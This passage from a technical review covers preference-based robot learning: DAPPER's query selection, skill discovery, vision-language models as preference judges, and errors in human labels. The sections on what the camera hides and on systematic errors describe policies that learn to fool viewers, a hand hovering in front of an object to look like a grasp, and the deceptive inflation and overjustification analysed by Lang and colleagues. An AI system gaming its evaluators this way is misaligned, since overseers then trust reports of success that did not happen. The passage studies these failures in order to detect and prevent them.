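*DAPPER* also learned fastest in the tasks with four and six features, both at the "Medium" threshold. All methods tended to need more queries as the number of features grew. With six features, the single-policy methods produced very few queries that the annotator could decide. Some of this difficulty comes from the formula, which shrinks a difference in a single feature when there are more features. The researchers expect that *DAPPER* may reach a limit with more than six features.

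### Computing time and people's time

Training each policy from scratch takes most of the time in a *DAPPER* round, while refitting the reward model and the discriminator takes only a few seconds. The baseline can use much shorter rounds because it continues from the previous policy. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore also ran the baseline with 30 or 10 updates per round instead of 300, on the posture task at "Medium".

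With 30 updates, the baseline took about 40% as long as it did with 300, but still about twice as long as *DAPPER*. With 10 updates, it took longer than with 30, because it needed more rounds and most of each round was spent collecting answers.

The difference in human effort is larger. Answering takes 70 seconds of a 13- to 14-minute *DAPPER* round, or 9%. If training time is proportional to the number of updates, a baseline round with 30 updates takes about 75 seconds of training plus the same 70 seconds of answering, so answering would take almost half the round. For every hour that *DAPPER* needs, with about 5 minutes of answering, the baseline would need two hours, with about 58 minutes of answering. That is roughly eleven times the effort, close to the researchers' estimate that *DAPPER* needs a tenth of the queries.

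For larger systems, training from scratch for 300 updates in every round may take too much computation. Kadokawa and colleagues suggest starting each policy partly trained, as long as this does not bring policy bias back, or using meta-learning to find a starting point from which many different policies can be learned quickly. They have not tested either idea.

They also trained a crawling gait in simulation and ran it on a real ANYmal. During training, they randomised sensor noise and physical parameters so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real robot. The reward model needed the exact features only in simulation. The demonstration shows that the learned gait can work on hardware, but the paper presents it in pictures and a video and does not measure how close the real robot came to the target posture and rhythm.

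### How much of the gain comes from discriminability

Unlike the baseline, *DAPPER* trains policies from scratch, compares clips from different policies, rewards discriminability and uses the discriminator when choosing pairs. The experiments only partly separate the effects of these changes.

At a threshold of zero, no method loses answers to "Can't decide", yet the baseline still needed more queries than *DAPPER*. Diversity is the most likely cause of this part of the gain, since a higher answer rate can't explain it. Answers about very different postures give the reward model information about more of the range, and a fresh policy can move straight to a newly promising posture without unlearning an old one.

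The discriminability reward helps most clearly at "Large", where removing it more than tripled the number of queries. But it may help partly by making the policies more varied, which would be useful even to an annotator who never hesitated. Testing with and without the reward at threshold zero would help check this. Every pair would be decidable, so the discriminator would have nothing to learn, and any remaining benefit would have to come from something else.

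Another useful experiment would continue training from the previous policy but compare each new version with much older ones. In the earlier example, where the robot rises by 2 cm a round, versions six rounds apart differ by 12 cm, which is enough for an answer at the "Small" threshold. If this worked nearly as well as *DAPPER*, most of the benefit would come from comparing different policies, and the extra training needed to start from scratch would be unnecessary.

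Even *DAPPER* stops learning at very high thresholds. In the posture task, for example, at a threshold of 0.6 the annotator could rank even a perfect policy only against one with a distance above 0.6, which has to be near the worst corner of the range. The software gets no answers until it has trained both kinds of policy, and without answers it can find them only by chance.

### Learning varied skills before the first question

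*DAPPER* builds up its variety over many rounds. Mu and colleagues, in *S-EPOA*, instead have the robot learn a collection of different behaviours before anyone answers a query. They use *skill discovery*, in which a policy receives a skill code $z$ along with the state and learns to behave differently for each code. A typical reward for this stage is

$$r_{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

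where $p(s)$ is how often the robot visits state $s$ overall and $q(s \mid z)$ is the estimated probability of visiting it under skill $z$. The reward is high for states that are typical of one skill and rare otherwise. If the robot is in some state 1% of the time overall but 20% of the time under one skill, that skill earns $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ there. A state that is equally common under every skill earns zero.

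Once the queries begin, the software estimates each skill's return from the current reward model. It then scores a possible pair of clips, from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$, as

$$I = \big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\,\big(1 + \text{Var}(P)\big)$$

where $R$ is the estimated return and $\text{Var}(P)$ is how much several reward models disagree about which clip the person will prefer. The software rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1. A pair with the largest possible difference and no disagreement scores 2, as does a pair with no difference and the most disagreement. A pair halfway up both scales scores 2.25, so the formula favours a balance. However, it never rules out a pair just because the two skills look equally good.

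Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that answers at random when the returns of the two runs are too close. The table shows the share of queries in which this teacher could tell the two runs apart at the strictest setting they tested.

| Task | Skill-based selection | Selection by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 48% | 33% |
| Walker running | 46% | 24% |
| Quadruped walking | 38% | 36% |
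| Quadruped running | 29% | 25% |

The improvement is large for the two-legged figures but small for the four-legged ones. People's labels also matched the true returns more often with skill-based selection.

In an ablation on quadruped running, learning the skills first considerably improved performance under both selection methods, and skill-based selection improved it further. Skill-based selection barely changed the share of distinguishable queries on this task, so the benefit probably came mainly from the varied behaviour. The method also learned faster than its competitors when the teacher made no errors, which is consistent with *DAPPER*'s advantage at threshold zero.

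With only 500 queries, *S-EPOA* reached an average return of 444 on one task and SURF reached 404. SURF's results varied by 116 between runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The learning curves are stronger evidence, as they show *S-EPOA* beating its competitors in most environments.

Skills learned without the person's answers may differ in ways that don't matter to that person. For example, a quadruped could discover twenty ways of lying on its side, all equally useless for running. Discovered skills could supply the first round of comparisons, and *DAPPER*'s discriminability reward could then guide later policies.

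*PB²* addresses the related problem of preference-based methods settling too early on a mediocre policy. It trains a population of policies, so there are always several sources of behaviour to compare.

### Replacing the person with a vision-language model

*Vision-language models* take in images as well as text and could answer queries in a person's place. Kadokawa and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5 on the posture task. For each query, they gave the model three frames from each of three videos, one of the target posture and two of the candidates, with the robot's body marked in red. They told it to estimate height and tilt in every frame, apply Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and answer "Can't decide" if neither feature differed significantly. They added the test because such models rarely choose that option on their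 own.

| Measure, over five runs | *DAPPER* | Single-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided queries | 23.6% | 46.9% |
| Label accuracy | 84.7% | 61.9% |
| Smallest distance to the ideal | 0.005 | 0.318 |

Out of every 100 queries, *DAPPER* obtained about 65 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, compared with 33 correct and 20 wrong for the baseline. The baseline's best policy was as far from the ideal as a level robot 18 cm too high or too low, so it learned almost nothing. *DAPPER*'s best policy came within the equivalent of 3 mm. The answer rates and accuracies varied between runs by 13 to 16 percentage points, but the difference in the final policies is far too large to be chance.

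The statistical test in the prompt is crude. Three frames are a very small sample, and frames from the same steady walk are not independent. If the tests for the two features are independent, a cutoff of $p < 0.1$ for each gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive when neither feature differs. The instructions also don't cover the case where one robot is closer in height and the other in tilt. A more careful procedure might produce better labels for both methods.

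### Do models hesitate over the same pairs as people?

In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how five open vision-language models respond as the difference between two images grows. They took pairs of images from a successful demonstration of a robot-arm task and varied the number of frames between them. The later image normally shows more progress, so the correct answer is known. The table gives averages for a prompt that encouraged caution.

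| Frames apart | No preference | Accuracy of stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | nearly 100% |

The curve has the same general shape as the one for people in the *DAPPER* test. However, the models still gave no preference for more than a quarter of the pairs with the widest gaps, while people made a choice in every query with a gap above 0.4. The last two rows cover fewer tasks than the others, so part of the change may come from the tasks.

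This test can't separate visible difference from preference discriminability, because images further apart in time in a successful demonstration usually differ more in both appearance and progress. A model might be much less certain when comparing two failures that look nothing alike, such as the robots at 29 and 61 cm. *PRIMT* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that vision-language models generally agreed more with human experts when the trajectories looked more different, and that language models reading text descriptions were more accurate when the motions differed more in how they unfolded over time.

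Some models rarely answer "no preference" when comparing images. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested two small models on images from seven robot-arm tasks, presenting every pair from a set of 100 images per task in both orders. One model answered "no preference" in at most 1% of comparisons, and the other in 6 to 7%. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%.

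The model that almost never abstained also had a strong bias towards the second image. For a task in which the arm opens a window, it chose the second image in 9,361 of 10,000 comparisons and the first in 639. A model that chooses the same image in both orders must answer "first" exactly once for that pair, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images (13%) can have received consistent answers. Asking about each pair in both orders and treating a contradiction as "can't decide" would remove most of these false preferences, but would double the number of queries.

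Müller and Kudenko tolerate poor labels by using them only to supplement a true reward for completing the task. They apply *potential-based reward shaping*, which rewards the robot for moving to states rated more highly based on the labels. This leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so bad labels can slow learning but not change its goal. The method works when software can detect success, such as when a window is open, but there is no such signal for a person's preferred style of walking.

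### Choosing and creating pairs for a model

*SPEAR* trains a predictor of whether the vision-language model will state a preference, and multiplies its output by the expected information gain, giving the kind of combined score proposed in the previous section. Wu and colleagues compared it with RL-VLM-F, an established method in which a model judges random pairs of images. To reach a 30% success rate at opening a drawer, *SPEAR* used 960 queries, of which 29.6% drew no preference. RL-VLM-F used 1,640, of which 55.5% drew no preference. The two methods used similar numbers of usable labels, 676 and 729, so nearly all the reduction in queries came from avoiding those that would draw no preference.

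Each query took the model about 30 seconds, more than four times as long as the people in the *DAPPER* test needed. The whole process took 9.1 hours with *SPEAR* and 13.6 hours with RL-VLM-F. Unanswerable pairs waste time whether a model or a person is judging them.

For a further test on the drawer task, the researchers used a program that imitated the models' hesitation and mistakes.

| How the software chose pairs | Success halfway through training | Final success |
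|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 14% |
| By information gain | 3% | 21% |
| By ease of judgement | 22% | 70% |
| By both | 58% | 81% |

Ease mattered far more than information here. *CLARIFY* found the opposite: disagreement selection improved policies even though it lowered the answer rate. The final results for "ease" and "both" differ by less than the variation between runs, but the halfway results suggest that the combined score at least speeds up learning.

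*SPEAR* also needs varied behaviour to choose from. An untrained robot arm mostly moves without touching anything, so there is little progress to compare. Wu and colleagues have the vision-language model write a rough reward program based on measurable distances, which guides the arm towards the object. When progress under this reward stalls, the software switches to the reward it has learned from preferences. It also occasionally hands control to a random policy to keep the arm's behaviour varied. With neither measure, final success in an ablation was about 25%. It was 67% with only the rough reward, 74% with only the random policy and 88% with both. These differences are as large as those between selection methods, which supports the idea that creating better pairs matters at least as much as choosing among them.

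### How far a better model helps

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge random pairs and rank groups of three to five images. On a drawer-opening task, policies trained on the model's pairwise labels succeeded 89 to 92% of the time, about as often as policies trained on labels computed from the true reward (86%). On closing a door, the best version using the model's judgements succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 100% for the true-reward labels. On pressing a button, the rates were 45% and 88%. Ranking several images at once gave no reliable advantage over judging pairs.

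The researchers had to try several camera positions and make the robot transparent so it would not block the view. Much of the difficulty with model labels may therefore come from what the image shows. People can have the same problem, but a person who can't see the drawer handle behind the arm can ask for another camera angle.

In preliminary tests, Katkuri and colleagues trained no successful policy with a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, as the judge, on a task that only required reaching for a point. Wu and colleagues used the same model to train a real robot arm to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, with 500 to 720 comparisons per task. The tasks and training differ too much for a direct comparison, and the rough starting reward may explain much of the success on the real robot. Still, the contrast suggests that a model's usefulness as a judge depends heavily on the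 pairs and instructions it is given.

Accuracy also varies with the task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several older models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task, while some small open models reached 85 or 90% on some tasks in the video game Minecraft but were unreliable on others. Before using a model as a judge for a task, an engineer should therefore measure its accuracy on that task, including on some close pairs.

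Preference labels can also come from both a model and a more reliable judge. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) combine easily obtained but noisy labels from a small vision-language model with a limited number of answers from an accurate source, which they also use to improve the model. On several robot-arm tasks, this matched or beat earlier methods with up to 80% fewer accurate answers, and reusing the improved model on new tasks raised the total reduction to as much as 90%. If the accurate source is a person, discriminability still matters for the remaining queries. A pair that is hard for the model to judge because of a poor camera angle may be easy for someone who sees the full video, but two trajectories equally far from the ideal will be hard for both to tell apart.

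## When an easy judgement is wrong

Preference discriminability measures how easily a person can choose between two trajectories, not whether the choice is right. Here, a choice is right if the person would still make it after seeing everything they care about in both trajectories. In the *DAPPER* human test, participants made no mistakes when the gap was above 0.3, but the test covered only two clearly visible features. In other tasks, a person can choose quickly and confidently and still be wrong.

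| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | One robot walks level at the ideal 45 cm and another crouches at 29 cm. The viewer immediately picks the first. | One robot hand grips a ball clumsily. Another hovers in front of a ball and seems to hold it neatly. The viewer immediately picks the second. |
| Hard to judge | Two level robots walk at 45 and 47 cm. The viewer hesitates, then picks the one at 45 cm. | The viewer hesitates over the same two robots, then picks the one at 47 cm. |

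Signs that a pair is hard to judge include "Can't decide" answers and slow responses. The hovering hand produces neither. A discriminator trained on past answers would correctly rate the pair as easy, because people do find it easy to judge.

Asking more people may not help either. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* describes studies in which people answered two-choice questions, including some chosen because most people get them wrong, and rated their confidence. People who gave the more popular answer were more confident, even when that answer was wrong. According to *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions*, this happened across about 20 tasks, probably because people with similar experience rely on the same cues. Viewers of the same video also share cues, so they may all agree on the wrong hand, and if the video makes them confident, they will probably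 also answer quickly.

### What the camera hides

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The robot could learn this without planning to trick anyone. If the hand happened to pass in front of the object early in training and viewers preferred that clip, the reward model would raise the score for that position, and the next policy would go there more often. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped viewers judge depth.

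Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what such training maximises. In their model, a viewer sees an observation $o(\tau)$ of the trajectory $\tau$, forms a belief $B$ about what really happened, and judges the return they expect under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

Here $G$ is the true return, and the sum is over everything that could have happened. Software that ignores the viewer's limited view learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

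Suppose a successful grasp is worth 10 and a failure 0. When the hand covers the object, viewers think there is an 80% chance that it has a grip, so the apparent return is 8. An attempt in full view succeeds 60% of the time and earns 6 on average. Training on the apparent return therefore favours covering the object, which actually earns 0. Viewers can also compare the misleading clip with a visible miss very easily. The apparent returns differ by 8, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that viewers will choose the misleading clip 99.97% of the time. A method that rewards discriminability would therefore encourage such clips.

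Lang and colleagues call this failure "deceptive inflation", meaning that the policy makes viewers overestimate its return. In another failure, "overjustification", the policy accepts a lower true return to make a good impression. For example, a robot might hold every object up to the camera before putting it away. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each trajectory always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal for the apparent return but not for the true one must show at least one of these failures.

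A second camera at the side would show the space between the hand and the object, but it would also give the viewer more to watch, and no camera can show how firmly the hand is gripping. Software could instead model what viewers believe. Given the 80% in the example, it could infer that people value the grasp, not the position of the hand. According to Lang and colleagues, this sometimes recovers the true return up to a constant, but in other cases several returns fit the answers equally well. Their analysis also assumes that the viewer's beliefs are known, which would be hard to achieve in practice.

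### When the software misreads a sound judgement

Sometimes the person judges well but the software draws the wrong conclusion. Most reward models assume that people compare *partial returns*, the total reward within each clip. People may instead compare *regret*, which also takes account of where a clip starts and where it leaves the robot. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

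$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[R + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $R$ is the partial return and $V^*$ is the most reward the robot could still earn from a given state.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a delivery vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the vehicle is five moves from the destination, so it can earn at most 45. In one clip, it makes two moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, while in the other it makes two moves towards the destination.

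| Clip | Partial return | Most it can still earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | -1 | 43 | 3 |
| Heads for the destination | -2 | 47 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher partial return, but the second has less regret, and most viewers would probably prefer the second without hesitation. A preference model based on partial return assigns that choice a probability of only 27%. Fitting the reward model to that choice may set the value of coins too low, and the vehicle could then ignore a coin directly on its route.

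In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested both assumptions on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned a similar delivery game. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither predicted them very well. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which means that regret typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%.

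The choice of model also affected the learned behaviour. With small sets of answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model did. With large sets, both models did well, but Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial return model. Without that batch, that model's policy did worse than one that moved at random.

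Showing complete runs instead of short clips can remove the conflict. Partial return and regret make the same prediction if both runs start in the same state, end when the task is over and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) asks people to compare whole trajectories for a similar reason. However, each comparison takes longer to watch.

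Another approach changes how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people followed either model closely after training, or when the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret. Showing these values requires knowing the true reward, so it is useful only as a test. In a follow-up experiment that had people apply their training to a new task, their answers did not fit one of the models, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question is easier, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

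### Differences that should not matter

A person may also choose a trajectory for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a livelier gait when the question is about posture. Even if the person ignores the gait, the reward model may learn to reward a livelier gait if it often appears with better posture.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of this problem for training language models. Their Distance Calibrated Reward Margin divides the wanted difference between two answers by the total difference:

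$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

In the numerator, $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the answers' scores from a reward model, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley-Terry. In the denominator, $e_\Delta$ is the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the language model assigns to them. A high value means that the answers differ mainly in quality.

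Across training sets, this ratio correlated at 0.59 with a language model's improvement, while the reward difference alone correlated at 0.43. In the worst sets, the answer labelled as better always came from a stronger model. Those answers also contained more emojis, and the trained models picked up such habits of style. For the two models in the main results, six of the eight benchmark scores fell after training.

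The formula was designed for text, but a robot version could divide the gap by the visible difference. The ratio is 1 for level robots at 45 and 53 cm, because the whole visible difference brings one closer to the ideal. It is one third for robots at 37 and 61 cm, and zero for robots at 29 and 61 cm. The denominator should also include unlisted differences, such as sideways drift. *DAPPER*'s constraints on walking already limit many of these, which helps because policies trained from scratch could otherwise differ in many irrelevant ways.

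A ratio like this still depends on a correct estimate of the wanted difference. If the reward model already rewards emojis or a lively gait, that irrelevant difference counts as a wanted one and the pair gets a high score.

### What clear pairs leave out

Selecting easy pairs can distort the learned reward even if every answer is right. Suppose a person cares mostly about posture, but would accept a distance from the ideal posture up to 0.1 larger in exchange for smoother movement. If the person compares only pairs whose distances differ by more than 0.4, smoothness can never change which trajectory they prefer. A reward model that ignores smoothness will therefore fit every answer.

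Random variation in people's answers would reveal only a little about smoothness. If the difference in score is ten times the gap, as in earlier examples, smoothness contributes 1 point and a posture gap of 0.4 contributes 4. The total difference is therefore 5 when the robot with the better posture is also smoother, and 3 when it is less smooth. By the formula for Fisher information, these pairs give the reward model on average about an eighth as much information about smoothness as a pair with equal postures. Even if people could not decide on 60% of the equal-posture pairs and the software discarded those answers, equal-posture pairs would still give about three times as much information per query.

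Clear pairs can also make two qualities impossible to separate. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. Likewise, a well-trained robot may be both smoother and closer to the ideal height than a poorly trained one. If every comparison is between a good robot and a bad one, you can't tell from the answers which quality the person cares about.

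The reward model in *DAPPER* takes only a list of features as input, and Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that up to six features may miss subtle preferences about smoothness, energy efficiency or style. If a person chooses the smoother robot and smoothness is not on the list, the reward model can only attribute the choice to height, tilt or gait, however many answers the person gives.

If smoothness is on the list, the software can show pairs of robots with matching postures that differ in how smoothly they move. It can also specify which feature to judge, as Merker, Walker and Bobu did, or choose some pairs at random. A viewer can hardly see energy use, so engineers could instead measure it and set a limit, much as *DAPPER* does for sideways movement.

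### Random and systematic errors

Kadokawa and colleagues point out that *DAPPER* still reached its target when GPT-5 supplied the labels and about 15% of them were wrong. This is encouraging, but the effect of wrong labels depends on which comparisons are mislabelled as well as how many.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes errors with a function $N(\tau_1, \tau_2)$, the probability that a person picks the wrong trajectory from a pair. $N$ is the same for every pair if errors are uniformly random, but varies with what the trajectories look like if errors are *feature-dependent*. The table compares two judges who are both right 85% of the time, in a task where the hand hides the object in 15% of pairs.

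| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all pairs | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy when the object is visible | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy when the hand hides the object | 85% | 0% |
| Majority of seven answers about a hidden object | Right 99% of the time | Always wrong |

More answers cancel random errors but increase the reward model's confidence in systematic ones. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. If hiding the object earns the highest score, later policies will do it more often and the share of wrong answers will rise above 15%. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed the general pattern in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, where policies trained on a mistaken reward moved away from the behaviour in the reward model's training data and earned high predicted rewards but low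 true ones. Irrelevant features, wrong labels and hidden information could all make the mistake worse.

GPT-5's errors evidently did not lead *DAPPER* to a wrong posture, but they might have if GPT-5 had consistently mistaken a particular crouch for the ideal.

Kadokawa and colleagues suggest combining *DAPPER* with noise-robust training, which filters out inconsistent answers or limits the influence of labels that look wrong. This works best when errors contradict the other answers. If nearly everyone is fooled by the hovering hand, the wrong answers agree with one another, and a filter may discard the few correct ones. The model used by Christiano and colleagues has a similar limit, because it assumes the same 10% chance of a random answer for every pair.

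Finding systematic errors requires information beyond the person's answers. A simulator records whether the object left the table, so the software can mix in queries with known answers. It can then calculate accuracy separately for each kind of pair, because averaging over all kinds could hide the problem, as the table shows. Knox and colleagues did a simple version of this check by removing the data of anyone who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it. If a person gets all 20 checks of one kind right, their error rate on such pairs is probably below 14%.

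Such checks can catch only the mistakes that an engineer thought to test for, and there is no correct answer against which to test a person's taste in walking styles. The person can still inspect the finished policy by watching complete runs in slow motion and from camera angles they did not see during training. For example, a hand that only appears to hold the ball would be obvious from the side.
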